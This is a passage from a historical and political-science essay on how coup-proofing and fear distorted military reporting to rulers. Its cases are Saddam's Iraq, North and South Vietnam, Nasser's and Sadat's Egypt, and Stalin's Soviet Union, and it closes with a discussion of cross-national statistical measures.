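Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 after consulting only his son-in-law. The army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, then wrote two reports warning that war with America was inevitable and that Iraq would lose. By Khazraji's account, Saddam grew angry at a meeting on 18 September and ended it before Khazraji had finished. Khazraji lost his post before the American attack. His treatment discouraged others from giving similar warnings, but Saddam had heard at least one accurate forecast before the war.

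In a recording from that autumn, Saddam told his closest advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from the press and political analysis, because such analysis was his own speciality. An intelligence officer who sent him no assessment of American intentions was therefore obeying an order. Saddam said this himself before the defeat, so no general could have invented it afterwards as an excuse.

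An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait early in 1991 and then stopped. Saddam took the halt as a sign that the Americans feared casualties, and he counted his own survival as a victory. The revolts that followed among the Shi'a in the south and the Kurds in the north alarmed him far more. According to Hamdani, he then gave the armed forces three priorities, in order: to secure the regime, to prepare for regional threats, and to defend against another American-led attack. Foreign minister Tariq Aziz, the defence minister, Saddam's personal secretary and Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid told U.S. Joint Forces Command the same.

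Saddam ordered studies of the defeat that could have corrected his view of it. Officers held conferences and wrote reports on the war for more than four years, but they had to assume that invading Kuwait had been militarily sound, and they avoided anything that touched on his prestige. At a recorded session in about 1993, the commander of the Republican Guard listed its achievements. He claimed it had deployed so cleverly that American nuclear-tipped Pershing missiles were useless, though the Americans had not deployed any. He also presented the Guard's losses as small given how heavily it had been bombed.

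That last claim shows how a partly true report can mislead. Dispersing and digging in probably did save men from air attack, and the Iraqi army made both into something close to a doctrine. But massed tanks can easily destroy scattered units, as the Guard had discovered in 1991. Because the army could discuss only its successes, it retained the lesson about bombing but not the one about tanks.

Some officers were still candid with Saddam in 1994. In October he told senior Guard officers that he meant to invade Kuwait again. Their commander promised an easy victory, but some division commanders gently warned Saddam that their men could not yet fight American forces. Saddam considered imprisoning the most outspoken of them, but instead told him not to read so much.

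In December 1995 Hamdani told a military conference, with Saddam present, that Iraq should give up its heavy armoured army and prepare for guerrilla war, because American air power would destroy anything else. Saddam accused him of thinking like an American. Two other speakers who had planned to say similar things changed their papers. Hamdani says the air force had to deliver a study about two days later. The study had predicted that the air force would be finished as a fighting force by the end of 1996, but its officers rewrote it to predict an improvement.

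Hamdani suffered little for this speech and went on to command one of the two Guard corps that defended Baghdad in 2003. In a note, U.S. Joint Forces Command calls Saddam's anger more theatrical than real, since he had himself ordered studies of other countries' wars against the Americans. Other officers fared worse. According to a 2004 newspaper interview, a brigadier spent more than a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones.

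Frank officers did not always die, contrary to a common claim. But an officer who could not tell whether he would be scolded or jailed for a year had good reason to say nothing. The speakers who changed their papers had seen Saddam do no more than ridicule a colleague.

### Readiness before the 2003 invasion

Hamdani, speaking from memory, said that lying became widespread in 1996 and 1997. Some of the reports that reached Saddam have survived. In November 2002 the defence minister, Sultan Hashim, wrote to him about a summer exercise called Golden Falcon, in which two army corps had supposedly taken part. Amid praise of God and of Saddam, he called it the widest and most successful exercise of its kind. U.S. Joint Forces Command found no sign that either corps had carried out any significant manoeuvre in the field. Unlike Saddam's incompetent relatives, Sultan had commanded brigades, divisions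 and corps over forty years, and his fellow officers had thought him one of the best soldiers in Iraq.

Giving important posts to close relatives didn't solve the problem either. Late in 2000 Saddam heard that about seventy military vehicles would not run, and he told his younger son Qusay, who would soon take charge of the Guard, to deal with it. Mechanics took payment for the repairs and returned the vehicles cleaned and freshly painted, but at a second inspection none of them would start. Qusay had already told his father that they worked, so he ordered his staff to keep the result from him. The story rests on a single classified report, but if it is true, even a son with no reason to want a coup chose to hide a failure rather than admit it.

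Saddam's personal secretary also controlled what reached him. According to Hamdani, several Guard commanders had decided in December 2002 to tell Saddam the truth about the army's condition, until the secretary told them to make him happy. The secretary later told interrogators that Saddam was largely unaware of the army's weaknesses because he had stopped visiting units and relied on written reports. Others accused the secretary of helping to deceive Saddam. Each of these men blamed someone else, but they agreed that the reports were false.

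Some bad news did reach Saddam. About two months before the invasion, he decided that his air force was too weak to fight the Americans and ordered its commanders to hide the aircraft. The air force flew no sorties, and American troops later dug planes out of the sand, which supports the account of the commander who described the order. The rewritten study of 1995 had therefore not permanently misled Saddam about his air force. He seems to have been much worse informed about his ground forces, perhaps because sanctions and years of American patrols had made the air force's weakness obvious.

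Orders that kept officers apart are easier to document than the officers' private fears. In 1996 Saddam forbade the staff of different security organisations to communicate with one another without a direct order from him or his secretary. The commander of the Special Republican Guard, which protected Baghdad, said after the war that he had never coordinated with any other force. The commander of the other Guard corps had to send out reconnaissance patrols to find the Iraqi units on his flanks. Hamdani had to make sure that all the informers in his headquarters, including those he was not supposed to know about, attended his staff meetings, so that none could report a secret gathering.

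The commanders of two Guard divisions had different degrees of freedom, though they served in the same army in the same year. The commander of the Baghdad Division needed approval from above to move a brigade, and staff officers who had never seen his sector chose positions for his smallest units. The commander of the Al-Nida Division, whose father was Saddam's cousin, planned his own training and telephoned other division commanders during the war to find out what was happening. When asked why he could do this, he said that he came from Tikrit, Saddam's home region, and the others did not.

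Saddam's trust gave the commander of the Al-Nida Division a better picture of the battle, as one would expect if fear of a coup was the reason for the restrictions on other commanders. It is less clear that this trust made the division better. The Al-Nida also received the best equipment, because it guarded the approach from Iran. In places, it dug up to four positions for shelter for every one it dug for fighting.

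The security services were poorly placed to tell Saddam what the army did not, because they had trouble informing themselves. Members of the security directorate complained in 1999 that official blocks on hostile websites hindered their research, and few officials with internet access dared to use it. The agencies collected serious Western studies of Iraq but gave equal weight to material from Masonic organisations. In 2001 the directorate warned Saddam that the cartoon character Pokémon was a Zionist plot.

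On 18 December 2002 the Guard's commanders learned that Saddam had a new plan for the defence of Baghdad. Units would hold a series of rings around the city and fall back together from one to the next. Hamdani objected, and Qusay replied that Saddam had already signed the plan. Hamdani described it as an amateur's idea that ignored the rivers and could not survive air attack. Another Iraqi general told the researchers that defence in concentric rings was standard doctrine at the Iraqi staff school, so the plan was less eccentric than Hamdani made it sound, though it may still have been a bad one. The meeting is stronger evidence that professional criticism did not get past Qusay.

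### The advance on Baghdad

Four days before the invasion, Saddam finished dividing the country into four regions, each under a trusted relative or party figure with authority over all the forces there. He wanted someone in each region who could suppress a revolt if bombing cut the lines to the capital. According to Sultan Hashim, the change made reports from the front much worse. News of the fighting along the Euphrates now came to Baghdad from politicians, and he did little more than collect it for Qusay.

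Party officials reported one success after another. On 24 March the army command publicly announced that the Al-Quds Army, a part-time militia, had stopped an American force and destroyed seven vehicles. U.S. Joint Forces Command concluded that this did not happen as described. The same day, a military adviser to a regional commander went to inspect the militia. Local leaders had assured him that 30,000 of its men were ready, but he could not find a tenth of them. Positions meant for about 200 men held fewer than 50. His hosts told him that the others were changing shifts and would be right back.

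The Fedayeen Saddam, a militia that Saddam founded in 1994 to put down revolts, had a more specific reason to hide defeats. Under regulations of January 1998, a section commander would be executed if his section was defeated, a platoon commander if two of his sections were, a company commander if two of his platoons were, and a regimental commander if two of his companies were. If a unit counted as defeated whenever its commander had incurred the penalty, the defeat of eight sections could condemn fifteen officers. Hiding information about state security was also punishable by death, but only if an officer's superiors found out. Thousands of Fedayeen fighters died attacking American columns in 2003, and party officials reported these attacks as great successes.

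Some of the officials may have believed the defence was working. The American 3rd Infantry Division screened the cities along the Euphrates and rarely entered them. At the end of March, US Marines pulled back from Diwaniyah to avoid revealing their next move. From inside a city, both manoeuvres could easily look like the result of successful resistance. Saddam had expected the Americans to stop when they met resistance, and they appeared to be doing so.

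On 30 March, Saddam's secretary told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. American tanks were then a hundred miles south of Baghdad, refuelling for the final advance. The message is better evidence of what the leadership believed than any press conference, because it was an instruction to Iraq's own diplomats and closed off a possible ceasefire. The defence ministry wrote "We are doing great" in a memorandum to its units on 6 April, when American troops were already at the capital's airport.

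That memorandum proves that the ministry was sending false news to its subordinates. Armies in trouble often send their troops cheerful messages, so it doesn't show whether anyone in the ministry believed the news or told Saddam the same. Writers often quote it as proof of how little Saddam knew, but that claim requires other evidence. A party militia commander who met an American tank in the middle of Baghdad said later that he had had no idea there were any near the city, so false news certainly reached people who needed accurate information.

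Saddam also received some accurate reports. A senior officer on the Guard's staff said that Saddam and Qusay discarded gloomy news or considered it exaggerated. A ruler who has heard reports of victories for two weeks has some reason to doubt the first officer who contradicts them. Saddam also made some of the worst errors himself. As the Americans prepared to push through the Karbala Gap, the main approach to Baghdad from the south-west, he decided that this attack was a feint and that the real one would come from Jordan. He shifted forces to meet it, and American aircraft destroyed many of them as they moved.

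### The weapons Iraq did not have

Before the invasion, the American and British governments believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The search afterwards found no stockpiles, and some investigators wondered whether Saddam had believed it too, because his scientists had convinced him that imaginary programmes were real. If so, this would be the most extreme false assessment of military capability in the Iraqi record.

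Iraq's weapons research involved fraud. The Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the arms industry, listed more than 170 research projects in its report for 2002–03. One official said that its leaders accepted orders for weapons they knew Iraq could not build, then faked plans and designs to show progress. The commission's head described university professors who exaggerated their results for money and cars. In late 2002 Saddam ordered the commission to supply a young hacker who claimed that he could infect American reconnaissance satellites with a virus.

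There is good evidence that Saddam did not think he had chemical or biological weapons ready for use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, al-Majid told interrogators that when members of the ruling council asked Saddam about such weapons, he answered that Iraq had none. Saddam refused to remove all doubt in public because doing so might encourage an Israeli attack. Charles Duelfer, who led the later part of the American search for weapons, concluded in his *Comprehensive Report* (2004) that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and that Saddam hoped to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended, in large part because he feared Iran. Duelfer also found that in December 2002 Saddam surprised his generals by telling them that Iraq had no such weapons.

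In that case, Saddam had misled his officers. They had planned for a war in which they might have chemical weapons, and learned only about three months before it began that they had none. The claim that scientists deceived Saddam is therefore weakest on chemical weapons, where it would matter most. It rests largely on testimony from men such as Aziz and the commission's head, who were talking about wonder weapons and procurement, and who were blaming others while their captors questioned them.

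Researchers still disagree about Saddam's intentions. The Council on Foreign Relations says he was deliberately ambiguous, trying to persuade the United Nations that the weapons were gone and his neighbours that he still had them. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), doubts that he had such a plan. Iraq had lied to inspectors and destroyed weapons in secret, so every honest disclosure exposed an old lie, and Iraqi leaders could not be sure that disclosure would end the sanctions. When they did decide to cooperate, they had trouble getting their subordinates to comply. Fear may have contributed, because officials who had been ordered for years to conceal information could not be certain that a new order to disclose it was sincere or would last.

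By late 2002 Saddam wanted inspectors to have full access so that President Bush would have no excuse for war. Few people abroad believed him, and he could not prove that the weapons were gone.

### What Saddam believed about America

Saddam's largest error was predicting that the Americans would not try to overthrow him. He based this prediction on public events, and officers' fear of giving him bad news had little to do with it. The United States had left Vietnam after losing about 58,000 dead, and Saddam believed that Iraq had lost almost as many in the fighting for Fao alone. American forces withdrew from Somalia after far fewer deaths. When Iraqi agents plotted to kill a former American president in 1993, the United States fired missiles at an intelligence headquarters at two in the morning, when it was nearly empty. The Americans again relied on bombing in Iraq in 1998 and in Serbia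 in 1999.

Saddam was reasoning from a consistent record of American behavior, and even a perfectly candid army could not have shown him that this pattern was about to end. He failed to see that the attacks of September 2001 had made the American government willing to accept risks it had avoided before. He also trusted France and Russia to prevent an invasion. In October 2002 his ambassador in Moscow passed on Russian assurances that President Putin opposed any attack. The assurances accurately described Russian policy, but Saddam overrated Russia's ability to stop one.

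A draft speech from 2002 suggests that Saddam meant what he said about American weakness, though many of the recordings come from speeches to officers, which leaves room for doubt. In the draft, he wrote that America would not attack because it had already achieved its aims in the region. Aziz persuaded him to cut some of the wording, but Saddam returned to the theme in public a month before the war, when everyone would soon see if he was wrong.

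His generals' testimony on this point is hard to use. Sultan Hashim said after the war that Iraqi professionals were not surprised at all by what the Americans did, but U.S. Joint Forces Command concludes that the whole leadership, military and civilian, was surprised when the ground invasion began together with the bombing. The command's study also includes statements that no Iraqi leader expected the Americans to reach Baghdad and that most knowledgeable Iraqis secretly expected an occupation. Its notes cite the same interview with the director of military intelligence for both, though the text attributes the first to the army's chief of staff. The air force commander admitted that he had expected another war like that of 1991. His admission of error is more believable than a claim to have known all along, and it suggests that at least some commanders shared Saddam's forecast.

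Fear helped sustain Saddam's forecast that the Americans, after their experience in Somalia, would use air strikes and avoid sending troops. In a recorded discussion in about 1995, a minister repeated this view back to him. Saddam could easily have mistaken such remarks for independent agreement.

Saddam's second line of reasoning depended much more on what his officers told him. If the Americans did invade, he expected Iraqi resistance to inflict such heavy losses that they would stop. This judgement about his own forces relied on militia strengths that no one had counted honestly, exercises that probably never took place, and weapons that existed only as drawings. Accurate reports might have led him to defend the country differently or to bargain earlier, but they would probably not have saved the army. Sultan Hashim thought that even a real defence would not have stopped the Americans,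 though it would have increased their losses.

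## Comparisons of armies in Vietnam, Egypt and the Soviet Union

The Iraqi records show frightened officers misleading a ruler, but they come from one regime, so it is hard to separate the effect of fear from Iraq's other features, including Saddam's own character. Comparing armies can help. If two armies share a culture, a level of wealth and a kind of government, but only one ruler fears a coup, the shared traits cannot explain a difference in how the armies report. Some other difference between them still could, because real armies always differ in more than one way.

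### North and South Vietnam

In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) applies this method to two pairs of states at war: Iran and Iraq, and North and South Vietnam. Both Vietnamese states had emerged from French rule and were poor, rural and authoritarian, and politicians interfered heavily in both armies. The South was fighting for its existence, so it had at least as much reason as the North to want an effective army.

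Many of the officers who served Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam's first leader, came from the colonial army he had opposed. In 1954 the chief of the general staff boasted that he could start a coup by picking up the telephone. Diem survived an assassination attempt in 1957, a coup attempt in 1960 and an air attack on his palace in 1962, before his generals overthrew and killed him in November 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, the South's president for most of the rest of the war, had plotted coups himself. North Vietnam had no coups or attempted coups. Its senior generals were also senior members of the Communist Party, and none of them questioned the party's right to control the army.

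Ability could harm a South Vietnamese officer's career. In 1957 the head of the American advisory mission complained that the army reassigned officers who did their jobs efficiently. Tran Van Don, a former general, said that Thieu kept good men out of high command because he expected them to overthrow him. Don had helped to overthrow Diem, so he understood how such men thought but was not a neutral witness. North Vietnamese leaders argued well into the 1960s about whether an officer should be a good communist or a good soldier, and those who favored military skill won.

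South Vietnamese units also trained very little. In the first half of 1969, 66% of the South's manoeuvre battalions did no training, and only 4% trained for a month or more. The Americans had made training a priority and provided the means for it, so a lack of resources was not the reason. With so few exercises, Saigon had little evidence of what those battalions could do.

Diem gave orders from the palace to corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. He and Thieu kept separate chains of command for the airborne troops, the marines and the rangers, so that the president could call on the others if one rebelled. Diem's brother ran a secret party, the Can Lao, which had so many informers on senior staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own officers. Thieu's government later forbade even informal communication among officers.

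North Vietnam's army had political officers in small units as well as large ones, but they left decisions in battle to the military commander. Units could talk freely to one another. In self-criticism sessions, soldiers discussed their recent performance and what needed to improve. Leaders of the war in the South travelled to Hanoi every year to consult the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Talmadge found that this army did not reward people for hiding problems or punish them for reporting unwelcome news.

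Her evidence for the two armies differs in quality. For the South she relies mainly on American advisers and on generals who spoke after their country had fallen, and both groups had reason to blame the government in Saigon. For the North she relies heavily on an official history and on party documents, which are better evidence of how the army was supposed to work, for example by discussing failures openly, than of how it worked in practice.

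North Vietnam also had a large security apparatus that watched its officers, so informers alone cannot explain the difference. In Talmadge's account, it looked mainly for popular unrest, foreign influence and moderates in the party leadership. An officer who discussed a failed attack with his neighbour was therefore less likely to be suspected of conspiring.

The battle of Ap Bac, in the Mekong Delta, shows how the South Vietnamese system worked in combat. On 2 January 1963 more than 1,000 South Vietnamese troops, with helicopters, artillery and armoured carriers, attacked about 350 communist guerrillas. The Civil Guard battalions on one flank answered to the province chief, who would not send them forward again after their first losses. The commander of the armoured carriers delayed for hours because he was reluctant to move without word from his own superiors. At dusk the corps commander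 had paratroopers dropped west of the village, which left the east open, and the guerrillas escaped overnight. About 80 South Vietnamese and three Americans died. The guerrillas wrote a detailed account of the battle, in which they counted 18 of their own dead and discussed their shortcomings.

John Paul Vann, the American adviser to the attacking division, thought that its commanders feared casualties because Diem did. By his account, Diem rebuked the corps commander for losses in October 1962, and the commander then began attacking places where he knew there were no guerrillas. Reports of such operations would have given Diem the impression that the army was active and meeting little resistance. If Vann was right, an officer who knew the facts was sending misleading reports because he feared Diem. But Vann was in an angry dispute with the American and South Vietnamese governments about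 the war, and much of the familiar story of Ap Bac depends on his account.

The American commander in Vietnam, General Paul Harkins, called Ap Bac a victory because the troops had taken their objective. He did not have to fear Diem's police, and his own president did not fear a coup. False optimism about the war therefore also had causes other than coup-proofing.

Comparing units within the South Vietnamese army avoids some of these difficulties. The 1st Division served around Hue and Da Nang, near the border with the North and too far from Saigon to stage a coup or prevent one. About 50,000 enemy fighters had moved into its area by the mid-1960s. The government gave command of the division to Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled officer with no interest in politics, who chose battalion commanders for their ability and held regular, realistic exercises. Truong had also just led the paratroopers who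 put down a protest movement in the region, so the government did not have to choose between loyalty and competence when it appointed him.

The 1st Division had the same American ally as the rest of the army, and its soldiers had no stronger nationalist cause, so neither foreign aid nor nationalism can fully explain the South's usual practices. American aid probably reinforced those practices, though. Talmadge notes that when southern units performed poorly, the Americans tended to send more help, which spared Saigon the danger that might have forced it to reform. Ideology is harder to dismiss as a reason for the North's better reporting, because self-criticism was a communist practice and might have improved reports even under a ruler who feared his generals.

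Talmadge's evidence on the 1st Division covers promotion and training, but she does not show that its reports to Saigon were more honest than those of other divisions. The Vietnamese comparison therefore provides good evidence for two of the three forms of distortion: commanders who misjudged what they saw, and separate commands that could not combine what they knew. It provides much weaker evidence for the third, the deliberate softening of reports out of fear.

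### Nasser, Amer and the war of 1967

Brooks also regards North Vietnam as an autocracy that could judge its own strategy well, but she gives a different explanation. She looks at whether the political leader or the generals hold more power, and how deeply they disagree about security and the army's own interests. Together, these two factors shape how well a state shares military information, tests its plans against its political aims, judges its own and enemy forces, and settles who makes the final decision.

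| Balance of power | Leader and generals largely agree | Leader and generals disagree deeply |
|---|---|---|
| Leader dominates | Information flows, debate is open and decisions are clear | The leader gets information and decides clearly, but debate suffers |
| Power is shared | Information flows, but plans fit political aims poorly and it is unclear who decides | Each side guards its information and disputes the other's right to decide |
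| Generals dominate | Decisions are clear, but generals neglect political considerations | The same |

Egypt is Brooks's main case because it remained an autocracy while the balance of power changed. In 1967 it was in the worst position in the table, partly because of coup-proofing. After seizing power in 1952, Gamal Abdel Nasser had his closest friend, Abdel Hakim Amer, appointed commander of the armed forces to protect himself from the army. Amer secured the army's loyalty but commanded badly in the Suez war of 1956. Nasser kept him, and Amer turned the army into his own power base. According to *Coups, Coup-Proofing, and Regime Formation in Egypt and Syria*, when Nasser tried to limit Amer's influence in 1962, Amer resigned, and senior officers gathered at headquarters and threatened mutiny. Unable to dismiss Amer, Nasser restored him and also made him vice president.

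The two men also competed through the intelligence services. In 1955 Nasser created an information bureau under a trusted aide, Sami Sharaf, largely to watch the armed forces. Amer ordered military intelligence to give Sharaf nothing without his or a close associate's permission, and from 1957 one of Amer's allies ran the civilian intelligence service. Sharaf quietly recruited officers as informants, which gave Nasser a second channel. But General al-Gamasy, who later became a field marshal, wrote in his memoirs that the intelligence services of those years, including military intelligence, paid more attention to Egyptian officers than to Israel.

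Shortly before the war, Nasser asked Amer whether the army was ready, and Amer replied, "Everything is fully prepared," according to Al Majalla's *Did Abdel Nasser's right-hand man commit suicide, or was he killed?* The chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, says in his memoirs that he endorsed reports in 1966 that Egypt's defence against Israel was deteriorating, and that he later found one of them in Amer's safe. If this is true, the warning reached Amer, one step below the president, but went no further. Manosevitz (2015), who reviews the memoirs in *Reconstructing A Shattered Egyptian Army*, points out that Fawzi disliked Amer and seems to admit no mistakes of his own.

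Nasser did receive some accurate information, however. *The Heikal Papers* (Aboul-Enein, 2005) summarises what the journalist Mohamed Heikal, a confidant who spent ten hours with Nasser on 9 June 1967, later wrote about Nasser's decisions. Nasser and Amer both ignored the general staff's advice that Egypt would need until about 1972 to absorb its new Soviet weapons. In May, Nasser sent Fawzi to look for the Israeli build-up that Moscow had reported near Syria. Fawzi found none, but Nasser trusted Soviet intelligence instead. In Brooks's version Nasser accepted the correction, but in both versions an accurate report reached him and did not change what he did.

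Three days before the war, Nasser told his general staff that Egypt could absorb an Israeli first strike and then hold the Sinai. Some air force commanders wanted Egypt to strike first. Nasser later claimed that he had also warned the head of the air force that Israel would probably attack the airfields on the Monday, as it did. The claim comes from a record of his conversation with Algeria's president that July, reported in Al Manassa's *Nasser after the Naksa* (2025). The claim is flattering to Nasser, and it fits poorly with Aboul-Enein's summary, in which diplomatic progress had given him no reason to suspect an attack. If the claim is true, Nasser predicted the attack correctly but misjudged whether his forces could survive it.

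On the morning of 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Anwar Sadat, then speaker of parliament, reached army headquarters at about eleven and heard that Egypt had just shot down four planes. Inside, he found Amer staring blankly, and others told him that the air force was gone. Nasser appeared a few minutes later and Amer began to blame the Americans, according to Sadat's account in Al Majalla's *The 1967 Naksa relived through the memoirs of Abdel Nasser's top generals*. That places Nasser at headquarters around midday, though by another account he did not learn the full extent of the damage until late afternoon. The accounts may both be right, if he heard about the disaster but not the figures.

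Nasser told Heikal that Amer had hidden the losses from him. But Abdel Latif al-Baghdadi, a former deputy of Nasser's who visited headquarters that day, remembered Amer telling him that nobody knew how many aircraft Egypt had lost, because nobody knew exactly how many it had. In that case Amer may have had no accurate figure to hide. A prompt and honest report might still have given Nasser time to plan for the army in the Sinai. On 6 June Amer ordered a general retreat and gave Fawzi 20 minutes to draft a plan.

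Nasser's explanation for the defeat changed over the summer. In mid-June he blamed Western arms deliveries to Israel. By July he blamed overconfidence, Israel's better training, and the appointment of unqualified men to sensitive posts on grounds of "security". In August he told his party's executive committee that the regime's failures were "fundamentally rooted in fear" and that Amer had last had military training in 1952. These records date from the weeks after the war, but by then Nasser had dismissed Amer and had good reason to blame him. His remark about fear concerned the whole political system, and he did not describe officers softening reports.

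The skill of the Israeli air force explains much of the defeat, and two of Egypt's best divisions were away fighting in Yemen. Neither fact explains why Nasser thought his army could withstand a first strike, since he knew the divisions were in Yemen and the general staff had warned him about the new weapons. The evidence from 1967 supports two forms of distortion, an incompetent commander who did not know the state of his own forces and rival organisations that kept information from each other. It gives little support to the idea that officers hid the truth out of fear, because Amer was powerful enough to block reports to Nasser without fearing him.

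### Sadat and the war of 1973

After the defeat Nasser put Fawzi in command of the armed forces, and Amer died in custody that September. Fawzi estimated that Egypt could have an air force as large as Israel's in six months but would need two and a half years to train it. He made repeated exercises central to rebuilding the army. Sadat, who became president in 1970, removed Fawzi the next year over an alleged coup plot. In 1972 Sadat dismissed the next war minister, who opposed fighting a limited war.

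Brooks credits Sadat with an arrangement that let him and his generals examine their options critically while he kept the power to overrule them. Together they planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the Sinai under the cover of air-defence missiles, and leave the rest to diplomacy. The plan was within the army's abilities. Egyptian troops crossed the canal on 6 October 1973 and overran most of the Israeli positions along it.

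Coup-proofing continued in the meantime. When Egypt badly needed pilots after 1967, Nasser made his air force commander dismiss ten accomplished instructors because they had relatives in the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that opposed Nasser. Sadat removed two war ministers in two years. The improvement in planning therefore fits Brooks's explanation better than one based only on a falling risk of coups. The biggest change was that the president could now control his commanders, whether or not he trusted them.

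Sadat tightened his control over operations once the crossing had succeeded. Syria, his ally, was losing ground, and he ordered an advance towards the Sinai passes, beyond the reach of most of his missiles. His chief of staff, Saad al-Shazli, and the commanders of both field armies objected. Sadat insisted, and Egypt lost about 250 tanks in the attack on 14 October. Israeli troops crossed to the western bank of the canal on the night of 15 October, and the first reports to reach Cairo described only a handful of tanks. Shazli wanted to bring armoured brigades back from the eastern bank to fight the Israelis. Sadat refused, fearing that a withdrawal would turn into a rout like the one in 1967.

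Sadat heard his officers' objections before the attack of 14 October, so poor reporting did not cause that defeat. The defeat is close to what Brooks predicts when a leader dominates generals with whom he disagrees. The misleading reports about the Israeli crossing can be explained without politics, because the Israelis crossed at night near the boundary between two Egyptian armies, where any army is likely to have a poor picture of events. An important source for these disputes is Shazli's memoirs, which he wrote after Sadat had dismissed him.

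Foreign aid and surprise explain much of Egypt's success on the first day. The Soviet Union had supplied the missiles, and its advisers had worked throughout the Egyptian forces. These advantages do not explain why Sadat, unlike Nasser, chose a plan his army could carry out. But after the defeat of 1967, even a badly informed president would have known that his army could not beat Israel outright.

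### Stalin and the German attack of 1941

Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Stalin received warnings of the plan, even though his officers had reason to fear giving him bad news. In 1937 and 1938 his police had killed much of the army's high command, including three of its five marshals. About 35,000 officers lost their posts, although roughly a third of them later returned. Stalin also had several successive heads of military intelligence shot. In July 1940 he removed another, Ivan Proskurov, who was known for plain speaking, and replaced him with Filipp Golikov.

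Talmadge classifies the Soviet army under Stalin as one organised to prevent coups, but she expects established one-party states, such as North Vietnam, to have little reason to fear their officers. The classification fits her theory only if Stalin's personal power mattered more than the party's institutions.

Warnings nevertheless reached Stalin from many sources. Soviet agents in Berlin reported German preparations, as did Richard Sorge, a spy with access to the German embassy in Tokyo. Winston Churchill sent a warning in April. Border troops could see German reconnaissance flights, and military intelligence counted more than 100 German divisions near the frontier by the start of June.

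Golikov's report to Stalin of 20 March 1941 is the best place to look for the influence of fear. It described a possible attack by three German army groups, towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, and gave a likely date between mid-May and mid-June. These details were close to the real plan. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence.

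Golikov knew what Stalin thought and what had happened to his predecessors, so fear may well have shaped this conclusion, but he may also have believed it. British intelligence assessors had nothing to fear from Churchill, and until about the end of May they too thought Hitler was more likely to be pressing Stalin for concessions than preparing to invade the Soviet Union. Golikov's staff also greatly overestimated the German forces facing Britain, which they believed were about as large as those in the east. This mistake made a German invasion of Britain look more plausible than it was.

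Stalin's part is clearer in his response to a report of 17 June. The head of state security, Vsevolod Merkulov, sent him word from an agent in the German air ministry that preparations for the attack were complete and it could come at any time. Nobody had softened the warning, but Stalin wrote an obscene note on the report, saying that the agent was no source and was spreading disinformation.

Stalin had reasons for his disbelief, but they were inadequate. He did not expect Hitler to start a second war before finishing with Britain, and he expected an ultimatum before any attack. He distrusted British warnings because Britain would gain from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union, and his ideology led him to expect such traps from capitalist governments. The Germans encouraged his disbelief by spreading stories that their troops in the east were a cover for an invasion of Britain. Several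 warnings also gave dates that passed without an attack, and each made the next easier to dismiss, even though the German deployment kept growing.

Stalin also knew that his army was not ready. Its poor performance against Finland in the winter of 1939–40 had been too obvious to hide, and that spring he attended a long conference where commanders discussed what had gone wrong. This accurate view of his own forces gave him another reason to avoid anything that might provoke Germany and to distrust people whose warnings called for mobilisation.

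The division of Soviet intelligence made Stalin's error easier. Military intelligence and state security reported to him separately, and state security had no staff to weigh its agents' reports against other evidence. Stalin did much of this work himself. A joint staff might have noticed that independent sources agreed, although its members would still have had to tell him.

Fear may have affected reports more once the fighting began. On the evening of 22 June the Soviet general staff reported that the Germans had made only minor gains, and Moscow ordered counter-offensives that its broken armies could not carry out. But German bombing and sabotage had cut many telephone lines, and some headquarters had lost contact with their troops, so the staff could have been wrong without anyone lying to it. In July Stalin had the commander of the western front and several of his officers shot, which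 gave the survivors a new reason to hide retreats. The record before the invasion supports separation most clearly. It also suggests that fear affected officers' conclusions more than the facts they passed on, and that Stalin's disbelief did more damage than either effect.

Stalin later loosened some of his controls, as Saddam did after the loss of Fao. Talmadge writes that Stalin pushed for practices better suited to conventional war as Germany became the greatest danger to his rule, and that the army improved somewhat, helped by Allied aid.

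## Statistics across countries and officers' careers

A comparison of two armies can mislead if one of them is unusual in some way, such as having an exceptionally able division commander near Hue. Statistical studies reduce this danger by covering many wars or careers, but their measures are much cruder, because researchers who cannot read a country's military files can count soldiers, coups and deaths far more easily than honest reports.

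### Counting rival forces

The simplest measures of counterbalancing start from the size of a state's armed organisations, and Sudduth describes two of them. One is the number of men in paramilitary forces relative to the number in the regular army. The other is the effective number of military organisations. Researchers usually calculate it by squaring each force's share of total manpower, adding the squares, and dividing one by the sum:

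N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + ...)

An army of 100,000 and a guard of 50,000 have shares of two-thirds and one-third, so N is 1.8. If the two forces were the same size, N would be 2. With an army of 145,000 and a guard of 5,000, N is only 1.07, even if the guard has the newest tanks and a barracks beside the palace. N is also the same whether the two commanders share information every day or could be arrested for speaking to each other.

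The two measures give different results even for coups. In Sudduth's account of work by the political scientist Jonathan Powell, states with relatively large paramilitary forces had fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, but the effective number of organisations made no difference. Conclusions about coup-proofing can therefore depend on which index a researcher uses.

Other researchers have judged relations between rulers and armies by counting recent coups. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge, 2018) explains why this measure can be badly misleading. Neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, so both get the same score, even though American officers accept a strong norm against interfering in politics and Saddam had purged anyone who might have been able to replace him.

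Almost none of this work observes what officers told a ruler, because the documents are usually secret or lost. One exception, *Informing the Leader*, uses 5,400 texts from American crises during the Cold War to measure what advisers told presidents. Advisers' posts affected which information they stressed and how much uncertainty they conveyed, but not which policies they promoted. Some advisers concentrated on an adversary's forces and others on its politics, which are harder to assess. A leader who shuts out his diplomats therefore probably loses a kind of information that his generals are unlikely to provide. But American presidents did not fear coups, so these texts can't show how such fear affects advice. Studying that effect would require similar records from many dictatorships, and captured files like Iraq's are rare.

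### Losses in battle and defeat in war

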